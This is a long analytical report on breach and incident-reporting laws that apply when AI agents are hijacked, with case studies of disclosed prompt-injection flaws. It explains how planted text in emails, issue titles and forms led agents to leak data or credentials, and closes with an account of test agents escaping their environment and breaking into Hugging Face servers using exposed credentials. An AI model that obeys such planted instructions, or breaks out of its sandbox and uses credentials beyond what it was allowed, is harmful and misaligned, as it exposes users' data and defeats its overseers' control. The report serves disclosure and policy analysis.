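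But neither state's law covers the data in the leak case. Both require a name combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number, usable bank or card details, or medical information. Both also cover an email address or username together with a password. Neither list includes a home address or an ordinary order history. If 2,500 of the 4,000 customers live in the EU and the other 1,500 live in California and New York, the retailer must report the leak to an EU regulator but has no duty under these two state laws to tell the American customers.

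A few details in the inbox could change that, because customers email shops things like photographs of their driving licences to prove their age, or card numbers with the security code when a payment fails. If the agent forwarded one such message, the retailer would have to notify that customer. The retailer therefore has to search everything the agent sent out for listed data, which is harder in free text than in a database with labelled columns.

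California's law makes an exception for information that "an employee or agent" of the business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes. "Agent" here means someone who represents the company, not an AI agent. Even if the word did cover AI agents, the exception wouldn't help the retailer, because it ends when there is further unauthorised disclosure.

New York has an exception for inadvertent disclosures by people with authorised access, provided the company reasonably concludes that misuse or other listed harm is unlikely. An AI agent isn't a person, and a company could hardly conclude that an attacker is unlikely to misuse stolen data. Other states have broader exceptions for harmless breaches. In Florida, a company doesn't have to notify individuals if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach won't cause identity theft or other financial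 harm.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, wouldn't apply to an ordinary shop, but it would apply to a hospital using the same email agent. Datica's *What is a security incident?* quotes the government's summary of a breach as "an impermissible use or disclosure" that compromises the security or privacy of health information. This definition doesn't require a break-in, so a hijacked agent that emails out patients' records fits it. The rule presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must tell patients within 60 days of discovering a breach.

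### Tests and deleted files

The researcher's test doesn't trigger any of these laws, because the customers are invented and no personal data can be lost. It could still lead to a notification. When the supplier warns the 301 firms about the flaw, a careful firm will search its sent mail for earlier attacks. If it finds a real leak from three months ago, the GDPR's 72 hours for notification start at the discovery, because that is when the firm becomes aware of the leak.

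The damage case also falls outside breach notification law, because the deleted contracts contain no personal data. Real contracts usually name the people who signed them, so a company should check its own before assuming the law doesn't apply.

The agent might also delete the retailer's staff files, which include names, salaries and Social Security numbers. Under the GDPR, destroying personal data can be a breach even if nobody outside has seen it. Whether the retailer must report it depends largely on its backups. In two of the EDPB's invented cases, ransomware made files unusable, with no sign that the attacker had copied them. One company restored its data from a backup within hours and only had to record the breach internally. The other had no proper electronic backup and needed five working days to recover, so it had to notify the regulator. The same reasoning would apply if a hijacked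 agent deleted the files.

In California, the retailer would probably have no duty to notify, because the attacker destroyed the staff files without acquiring them. The outcome in New York is harder to predict. The state's law lists alteration as a sign of access, and deleting a file could count as altering it. But only the agent opened the folder, and the attacker may not have known what was in it.

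The table gives the likely result for each case, assuming that the data belongs to people whom the law in that column protects.

| What the hijacked agent does | GDPR | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends out a researcher's invented customer records | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Sends out names, addresses and ordinary order histories | Notify the authority, and also customers if the risk to them is high | No duty | No duty |
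| Sends out names with card numbers and security codes | Notify the authority and probably customers | Notify customers | Notify customers and state authorities |
| Deletes supplier contracts that contain no personal data | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Deletes staff files with Social Security numbers, leaving no backup | Notify the authority, and also staff if the risk to them is high | Probably no duty | Unclear |

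### When a company doesn't know what left

All these results depend on the retailer knowing what the agent did. In the leak case, the retailer was lucky to find a message in the sent folder. A hijacked agent with permission to delete email could remove that message. An agent that can open web pages could leak data without sending email, by opening a page on the attacker's website with a customer's details added to the address. The attacker would then find the details in the website's records.

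Suppose the retailer has 60,000 customers, the agent's login can open every order, and the hijacking exposes the data of 4,000 customers. If a log shows which records the agent opened and what it sent out, the retailer can identify those 4,000. Without a log, it knows only that between zero and 60,000 customers were affected. It could notify everyone, which would needlessly alarm up to 56,000 people, or notify nobody and hope that the agent sent out little data.

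The laws treat this uncertainty differently. The GDPR expects companies to have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, so a company that can't tell may also have to explain to the regulator why it lacked them. HIPAA's presumption also works against an organisation that has no evidence. In California and New York, the duty to notify depends on what the company knows or reasonably believes, so a company that keeps poor records may be less likely to have to notify anyone. This gives companies an incentive to keep poor records, which is particularly bad when they run agents.

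The same lack of detail makes it hard to find out how many notified breaches began with a prompt injection. Article 33 requires a company to describe the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and its response. The retailer could truthfully meet these requirements by reporting that an automated system had emailed 4,000 customers' records to an unauthorised recipient, and the regulator might classify the breach as a misaddressed email. EU regulators generally don't publish individual notifications. California publishes sample letters for breaches that affect more than 500 residents, but their descriptions of what happened can be just as general.

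Enforcement decisions usually explain the cause of a breach in more detail, but they can take years. Hackers stole British Airways customers' data in the summer of 2018, and the British regulator fined the airline in October 2020. If cases about AI agents take as long, decisions about hijackings from 2026 won't appear until about 2028, so the decisions published so far are a poor guide to how often hijackings cause breaches.

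## When cybersecurity and AI laws require an incident report

When a hijacked agent deletes the retailer's contracts, breach notification law doesn't apply, because no personal data is involved. Cybersecurity laws instead require reports when attackers exploit a flaw in a product or seriously disrupt an important service. American securities rules make listed companies disclose incidents that matter to investors. AI laws mostly require reports when an AI system causes serious harm.

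### Exploited products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering hijacking itself. It sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the rules start in December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. According to Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system whose owner hadn't agreed to this. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text it reads is a susceptibility, so a supplier could hardly argue that only coding errors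 count. Unlike the CVE rules, the definition has no exception for imperfect defences.

The duty to report does not depend on any particular harm, so the leak case and the damage case both qualify. The researcher's test does not qualify, because the researcher isn't malicious and owns the test system, but the Act allows anyone to report such a vulnerability voluntarily.

Deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Suppose the retailer sends the supplier the planted email and the agent's log at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the supplier immediately recognises that an attacker hijacked the agent, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Friday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Sunday. If the retailer complains only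 that the agent "deleted some files", the supplier may think it was an ordinary malfunction that doesn't require a report.

The final report is due within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A new version that restricts the agent's database login would start the 14 days because it mitigates hijacking. If only a complete fix counted, the supplier might never have to file a final report.

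Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. These include events that affect, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data, and events that lead to malicious code running on a user's system. English text that hijacks an agent probably isn't malicious code itself, but if it makes the agent download and run a program, as in CAISI's tests, the program could be.

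The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security response team and, in most cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. The team passes them to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, which could be sensible if a report contains a planted email that still works. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. In the retailer's case, the other 300 firms could learn of the incident this way.

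The Act covers an agent that customers install, along with the remote processing the agent depends on, but generally not a service that runs entirely on the supplier's servers. It would also not cover an agent that the retailer built for its own use, because nobody put that agent on the market.

As with CVE numbers, it's also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. A supplier that reported the model's general tendency to obey planted text as a single vulnerability might argue that this first report covers every later hijacking, so regulators would do better to count each missing limit as a separate vulnerability.

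### Disrupted services

The EU's NIS2 Directive applies to organisations that provide important services, such as energy, transport, healthcare and cloud computing. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Both of the retailer's cases fit that definition, but organisations only have to report "significant" incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the service or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

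An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Because the test includes what an incident could cause, a hospital might have to report a hijacked agent that started cancelling operations even if staff stopped it after the first cancellation.

NIS2's list of sectors includes online marketplaces but not ordinary shops like the retailer, which sells its own goods. The retailer's supplier is more likely to be covered if it is at least medium-sized, because a hosted agent may count as a cloud computing service. Under detailed EU rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data connected with the service. Those rules set no minimum number of records, so a leak of 4,000 order histories could qualify. NIS2 may therefore cover some hosted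 agents that the Cyber Resilience Act misses.

The directive works through national laws, which EU countries were supposed to have in place by October 2024, and several missed that deadline.

The United States has a similar law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but the duty to report hasn't started. It covers "substantial" incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for its final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*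 (2026).

CISA's 2024 proposal would have required covered companies to report incidents that caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or disrupted their ability to do business. The hijacking of an AI agent could do either. The proposal generally covered companies in critical sectors that were too large to count as small businesses. The government's list of these sectors includes shopping centres, so a national retail chain might have had to report, but a shop with 60,000 customers probably would not have. The final rule could be narrower, because many comments on the proposal asked for that.

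Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

In November, CISA released a new version of its reporting form, on which companies indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Hijacking doesn't fit well into any of these categories. It resembles social engineering, but the attacker manipulates a program instead of a person. The program has an insider's access but no disloyal intent. Two companies could report the same attack under different categories, and CISA might miss the connection. Companies also describe the attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, which may help if they describe the planted text and don't just choose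 a category.

### Incidents that matter to investors

Companies listed on American stock markets announce important events to investors on Form 8-K. Under Item 1.05 of the form, which took effect in December 2023, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

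The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises a company's information systems or the information in them. As under the GDPR, a hijacking can qualify even if the agent had valid permissions. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, such as a supplier's hosted agent. It includes a series of related occurrences, so a company hit by 50 small hijackings from the same attacker would have to consider their combined effect.

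Materiality is much harder to establish. If the retailer were a listed company with annual sales of $2 billion and spent $300,000 reconstructing its contracts, the cost would be 0.015% of sales, which investors would hardly notice. A small listed company might conclude that the attack was material if it could no longer prove what prices its main supplier had agreed to. The agent's supplier, if it were listed, might conclude the same, because the other 300 firms might cancel their subscriptions when they learned of the attack.

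An 8-K is public, unlike the reports to EU and American cybersecurity agencies. It has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and effects on the company, but the company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. A listed retailer could disclose "unauthorised activity involving a third-party application" without mentioning an AI agent. Investors could use that disclosure to value the company's shares, but other companies using the same agent wouldn't learn from it that they should disconnect the agent.

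### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, but not ordinary customer service.

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

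- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hijacking easily meets the first part of the definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as an AI system failing to perform as intended, and lists unexpected behaviour as an example. An indirect link to the harm is enough if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' own unexpected errors, but the user of a hijacked agent may not have made any.

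Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 requires providers to report harm, but not the compromise of a system alone. Suppose an attacker hijacks a bank's credit-scoring agent and makes it reveal its instructions, without affecting any applicant. He has shown that he can control a system that helps decide who gets a loan, but Article 73 doesn't require its provider to tell anyone. If he later uses the same method to make the agent refuse everyone in certain neighbourhoods, the provider probably has to report it, but by then he may have hijacked other banks' agents too.

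The draft sets a high threshold for several of the harms. The European Commission would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. A data leak might qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the draft sets no minimum number of victims, so a provider couldn't be sure that 4,000 would be enough. Someone who hides a line in a CV to get an interview almost certainly wouldn't cause a serious incident.

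The draft's test for serious property damage is easier to apply to machines than to deleted files. It depends on whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose, and the draft also mentions damage above 5% of the purchase price, but a folder of contracts has no purchase price. The guidance on critical infrastructure is more useful, because it treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. A hijacked agent that wiped a hospital's records could meet that part of the test if there were no backup. The disruption to the hospital would also have to be serious, and the agent would have to be a high-risk system.

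A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for critical infrastructure or for certain infringements that affect people in several countries. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates and changes to log files as examples. Notifying the authorities first is awkward when an agent is under attack, because the provider wants to change the agent's instructions and filters immediately. The provider can avoid most of the conflict by saving a copy of the old version and notifying the authorities before making the changes.

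The Commission's first stated aim is early warning of harmful patterns, but its draft also describes the focus on serious incidents as a way to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. These aims are in tension. Filtering makes sense for ordinary mistakes, which AI systems make all the time, but it suits hijackings less well. An attacker who has taken control of one high-risk system will probably try again, so a report would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

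### How the delays affect Article 73

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet. In July, the European Union adopted a separate law on AI as part of the Digital Omnibus. That law left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

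A provider could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can owe a report. A regulator could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted that result. The provider has the better argument, because the duty to report depends on a classification in Article 6, and the EU has postponed nearly all of that article.

High-risk systems put on the market before those dates will come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the reporting duty for years. But suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, and a regulator might see that as a significant change.

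The *Draft Guidance* also appears to have remained a draft, although the Commission planned to develop guidance on serious incidents during 2026, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

Under the new law, a company that develops both a model and a high-risk system built on it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office. Other providers report to national authorities. If one attack worked on a model developer's own recruitment agent and on a small supplier's agent built on the same model, the two reports would go first to different authorities. The authorities would have to compare the reports to notice that the attack was the same.

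### Developers of the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision. The Omnibus didn't postpone this requirement, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

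The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply. Signatories agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report problems (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The supplier of the retailer's agent could use that channel to send the developer the planted email. The developer would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to pass on.

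The code requires an initial report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is longer for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, have a five-day limit. This category comes closer to covering security compromises than anything in Article 3(49). It might include a campaign that hijacked thousands of agents, but almost certainly not a single hijacking at a clothing retailer.

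Regulators have already received a report of an incident involving AI agents, though not a hijacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

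Two American states have laws for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A hijacking that bankrupted the retailer would still be far below these thresholds.

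New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The leak and damage cases under each law

The table assumes that the supplier sells the agent in the EU and that the retailer's size and business are as described earlier.

| Law | First deadline | Status in December 2026 | Leak of 4,000 order histories | Deleted contracts |
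|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | 24 hours | Reporting in force since September | Supplier reports if the agent is a covered product | Supplier reports if the agent is a covered product |
| EU NIS2 Directive | 24 hours | In force through national laws | Possible duty for a supplier that counts as a cloud provider | Possible duty for a supplier that counts as a cloud provider |
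| US critical-infrastructure law | 72 hours | Final rule under White House review in November | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days after a finding of materiality | Took effect in December 2023 | Only for a listed company; probably not material | Only for a listed company; could be material to a small one |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Two to 15 days | Formally applies, but high-risk rules postponed | No duty; the agent isn't high-risk | No duty; the agent isn't high-risk |
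| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Two to 15 days under the code | Enforceable since August | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January | No duty | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No duty | No duty |

The retailer's cases fall under the cybersecurity laws but not the AI laws, even though the agent's use of a language model made the attack possible. This is mainly because the cybersecurity laws depend on what the attacker did to a product or service, while the AI laws cover only certain uses, very large models or severe harm.

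### Hijackings that nobody has to report

The damage case would probably go unreported if it happened entirely within the United States. Suppose an American supplier sells the agent only to American firms, and neither the supplier nor the retailer is listed on a stock exchange. State breach laws don't apply to contracts without personal data, the critical-infrastructure rule isn't in force, and the harm is far too small for SB 53. The retailer could lose every contract, and the supplier could choose not to tell its other customers.

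Agents that companies build for themselves are another gap, even in the EU. If the retailer had made its own agent, no manufacturer would have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The retailer would still have to report the leaked order histories under the GDPR, but not the deleted contracts. Any other firms that had built agents with the same weakness would get no warning.

Attacks on consumers' agents can also go unreported. Planted text on a web page might make someone's shopping agent buy an overpriced phone case. The buyer has no duty to report the attack and may think the agent just made a bad choice. In the EU, the agent's supplier would have to report the attack if the agent were a covered product and the supplier had reliable evidence of what happened, but a complaint about the purchase is unlikely to provide that evidence.

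These laws also don't generally require a report when a researcher demonstrates a hijacking or a filter stops a planted email. A duty to report every blocked email would overwhelm regulators with reports of little value. But a single demonstration can reveal a flaw that affects hundreds of customers. The law leaves demonstrations to coordinated disclosure and the CVE programme, where the supplier has much more discretion.

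Congress has considered closing some of these gaps. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have adapted the national vulnerability databases to AI and created a database for voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and it would not have required the retailer to report its incident.

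The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in the current Congress, focuses on testing. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing them. The bill addresses dangers such as loss of control, but it wouldn't require the supplier of an email agent to report an attack on one of its customers. To cover the damage case, a federal law would have to apply to ordinary suppliers or deployers of agents and require a report when an attacker takes control of an agent, even if the only harm is a folder of missing contracts.

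## How disclosed hijackings were handled

In June 2025, Microsoft gave a CVE number to a flaw that let attackers hijack its office assistant. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. That November, Anthropic scored a hijacking of one of its coding tools at 9.4, but the flaw got no CVE number or public advisory. Researchers had only demonstrated the two attacks, so both companies were largely free to decide whom to tell. Other suppliers have been just as inconsistent about disclosure, and in one 2026 case an attacker reached real users.

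### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work by searching the user's email and files and passing the most relevant parts to a model. In the EchoLeak attack, someone sends the user an email containing planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieves that email while answering a question, the instructions can make it leak any other private material it is working with.

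Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The patch took at least 90 days, counting from the last day of January to the first day of May, which is the full period Google's Project Zero normally allows for a fix.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft runs the service, so it was in a good position to know, but its customers had to rely on its statement.

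Aim called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, because the victim doesn't have to click on anything in the email. But Kumar and colleagues note that Copilot retrieved the email only during a conversation the user had started. A victim would therefore have remembered only asking Copilot an ordinary question. Kumar and colleagues class the case as demonstrated, because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

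The CVE record contains very little. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces its description, a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. The record classifies the weakness as CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, so a search for the narrower entry on prompt injection would miss one of the best-known examples. GCVE shows a dash in place of the affected version, and the dash was still there when CISA updated its notes on the record in November 2026, nearly 17 months after publication.

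The missing version hardly matters to customers, because Microsoft had already changed the service for everyone. Suppliers of other assistants had more to learn. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Each product combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. The CVE record doesn't mention that combination, but it links to Aim's account of the attack.

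Microsoft assigned the EchoLeak flaw a CVE number although customers had nothing to install. It had announced in June 2024 that it would do this for critical flaws in its cloud services. Under OpenAI's policy, problems on the company's own servers generally do not receive CVE numbers.

### Three bounties and no CVE numbers

Programmers use GitHub to store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change or reports a problem, and AI companies offer agents to do some of this work. Such an agent has to read what strangers write, and it often runs where the project keeps secret keys.

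Aonan Guan, the researcher who received $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, hijacked three of these agents with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case, text planted in a title, description or comment led the agent to reveal credentials. A thief could use a stolen AI key to run up the owner's bill, and might be able to use a stolen GitHub token to change the project's code.

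BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates of Guan's reports and the payments he received. He reported the Anthropic flaw on 17 October 2025, and Anthropic paid him on 25 November. He reported the Google flaw on 29 October and received $1,337 on 20 January 2026. He reported the GitHub flaw on 8 February, and GitHub paid him on 4 March. The amount Google paid was at first described as undisclosed, but a ThreatCluster repost of Guan's article confirms it.

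It is less clear what Anthropic fixed. BestHub says Anthropic released a fix on the day it paid, whereas The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions only a change to the security section of the documentation. Before paying, Anthropic had asked whether the method could steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. Guan showed that it could, and Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. Anthropic's $100 payment for a flaw it rated near the top of the scale is hard to explain unless it considered the model following an attacker's instructions to be outside the bounty and thought only the documentation needed correcting.

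GitHub first dismissed its report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", both predictable replies to a report of a hijacking. But it reopened the report and deployed a fix within 24 days of receiving it. GitHub hadn't relied only on its model to resist attacks. Three further protections filtered the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections, and Guan got past all of them. The CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to evasions, but a specific hole in a filter is one of the exceptions. GitHub's flaw therefore had a better claim to a CVE number than a report that the model had obeyed a cleverly worded instruction.

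None of the three companies had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory when Guan went public on 15 April 2026, 141 days after Anthropic paid him. Anthropic couldn't have assigned a number itself in 2025, because it wasn't yet a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), but it could have asked an existing CNA to assign one. Google and Microsoft had been CNAs for years.

The lack of CVE numbers and advisories mattered most for the Anthropic and Google tools, because projects can keep using old versions of them. The Next Web points out that security scanners won't flag an old version without a CVE number, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number even though its customers didn't need to do anything, whereas users of the Anthropic and Google tools needed to act but weren't told. A warning in the documentation mainly helps new users, since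 people who have already installed a tool are unlikely to read the instructions again.

The suppliers have a partial defence, because many projects using Anthropic's tool may have been safe from strangers. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a press article about the findings, reports that GitHub by default withholds secrets from certain jobs that outsiders trigger by proposing changes. This is a poor reason not to publish an advisory, but the advisory should specify which settings are dangerous.

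Conventional flaws in the same companies' agent software do get CVE numbers. The Next Web mentions three for Anthropic's Git server, a program that connects agents to code repositories. Suppliers seem to find it easier to number a flaw when they can point to faulty code, even if an attacker reaches the same secrets either way.

### Two platforms for building agents

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that an outsider could fill in an ordinary online form and make such an agent look up customer records and email them to him, which is almost exactly what happened in the retailer's leak case. Capsule reported the flaw to Microsoft in November 2025. Microsoft patched it in January 2026 and numbered it CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule published the details in April, and no victim is known.

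Microsoft accepted a vulnerability number for a flaw in its platform, although customers decide what each agent can reach. The patch can block the route that Capsule found but can't remove permissions that customers granted, so an agent allowed to read every record and email anyone will still be dangerous if someone finds another route. A customer who read only that Microsoft had patched the flaw would have little reason to check its agents' permissions.

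In October 2026, the firm Zenity reported a more far-reaching problem with a similar platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of a story in The Decoder, Zenity's researchers hijacked one publicly accessible agent and obtained its temporary credentials. With these, they could access every other AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region, read private conversations, download the agents' code and take stored passwords.

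The platform had given each agent a default role with permission to read, change and delete the other agents. This default probably qualifies for a CVE number under the CVE rules, since few customers would expect their public help agent to be able to delete the agent that handles payroll. ClawBeat's summary mentions neither a CVE number nor a response from Amazon. It advises customers to restrict the roles, which they can do only if they know about the problem.

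Zenity also found that an attacker could alter an agent's long-term memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. The agent might then keep following the attacker's instructions after its owner had corrected its permissions. A vendor that fixes a flaw like this needs to tell customers to inspect their agents' memories, as well as announce the fixed version.

### The unauthorised Cline package

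Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports on GitHub, which anyone with a GitHub account could post. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that text planted in a report's title could hijack the sorting agent, and that an attacker could go on from there to obtain the tokens Cline used to publish new releases.

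Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days later, and Cline removed the sorting agent within about an hour. Cline also replaced its tokens but missed one that still worked. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. The package installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. People downloaded it around 4,000 times in the about eight hours before Cline withdrew it and published an advisory.

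OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the attacker could have done by using the same token to deliver software that stole passwords. But this was still a realised hijacking by any reasonable definition, because thousands of installations received a program their owners hadn't asked for.

The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about publication. Cline removed the flaw the same day it was made public, after five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing. But publication also drew attention to Cline eight days before the attack. Khan says that another person found his test attack and used it against the real project, which suggests that researchers should keep even their experiments private. The direct cause of the bad release, though, was the token that Cline failed to cancel. If the company had answered in January, it would have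 had time to cancel the token without rushing.

An earlier advisory from Anthropic might also have helped. Guan had shown Anthropic the danger of letting an agent with access to secret keys read strangers' text, and the company had paid him in November, a month before Cline set up its sorting agent. Cline used a different Anthropic tool, and there were already many general warnings about prompt injection, so its developers might have ignored another. But an advisory with a severity score of 9.4 would at least have been harder to overlook than a paragraph in another product's documentation.

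In the table, a dash means that the detail is unconfirmed.

| Product | Supplier told | Fix | Details published | CVE number | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | None |
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | November 2025, possibly only to the documentation | April 2026 | None by April 2026 | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | October 2025 | — | April 2026 | None by April 2026 | None |
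| Copilot Studio | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | CVE-2026-21520 | None |
| Cline's sorting agent | January 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | — | Unauthorised package, about 4,000 downloads |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | February 2026 | March 2026 | April 2026 | None by April 2026 | None |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | — | — | October 2026 | — | None |

### Break-ins with no attacker

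In the most serious agent incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which no one had hijacked, searched other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, for the answers to a test. OpenAI was testing in July how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they found a way out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages.

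OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

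Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Both companies had found the same outside storage account in their investigations. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

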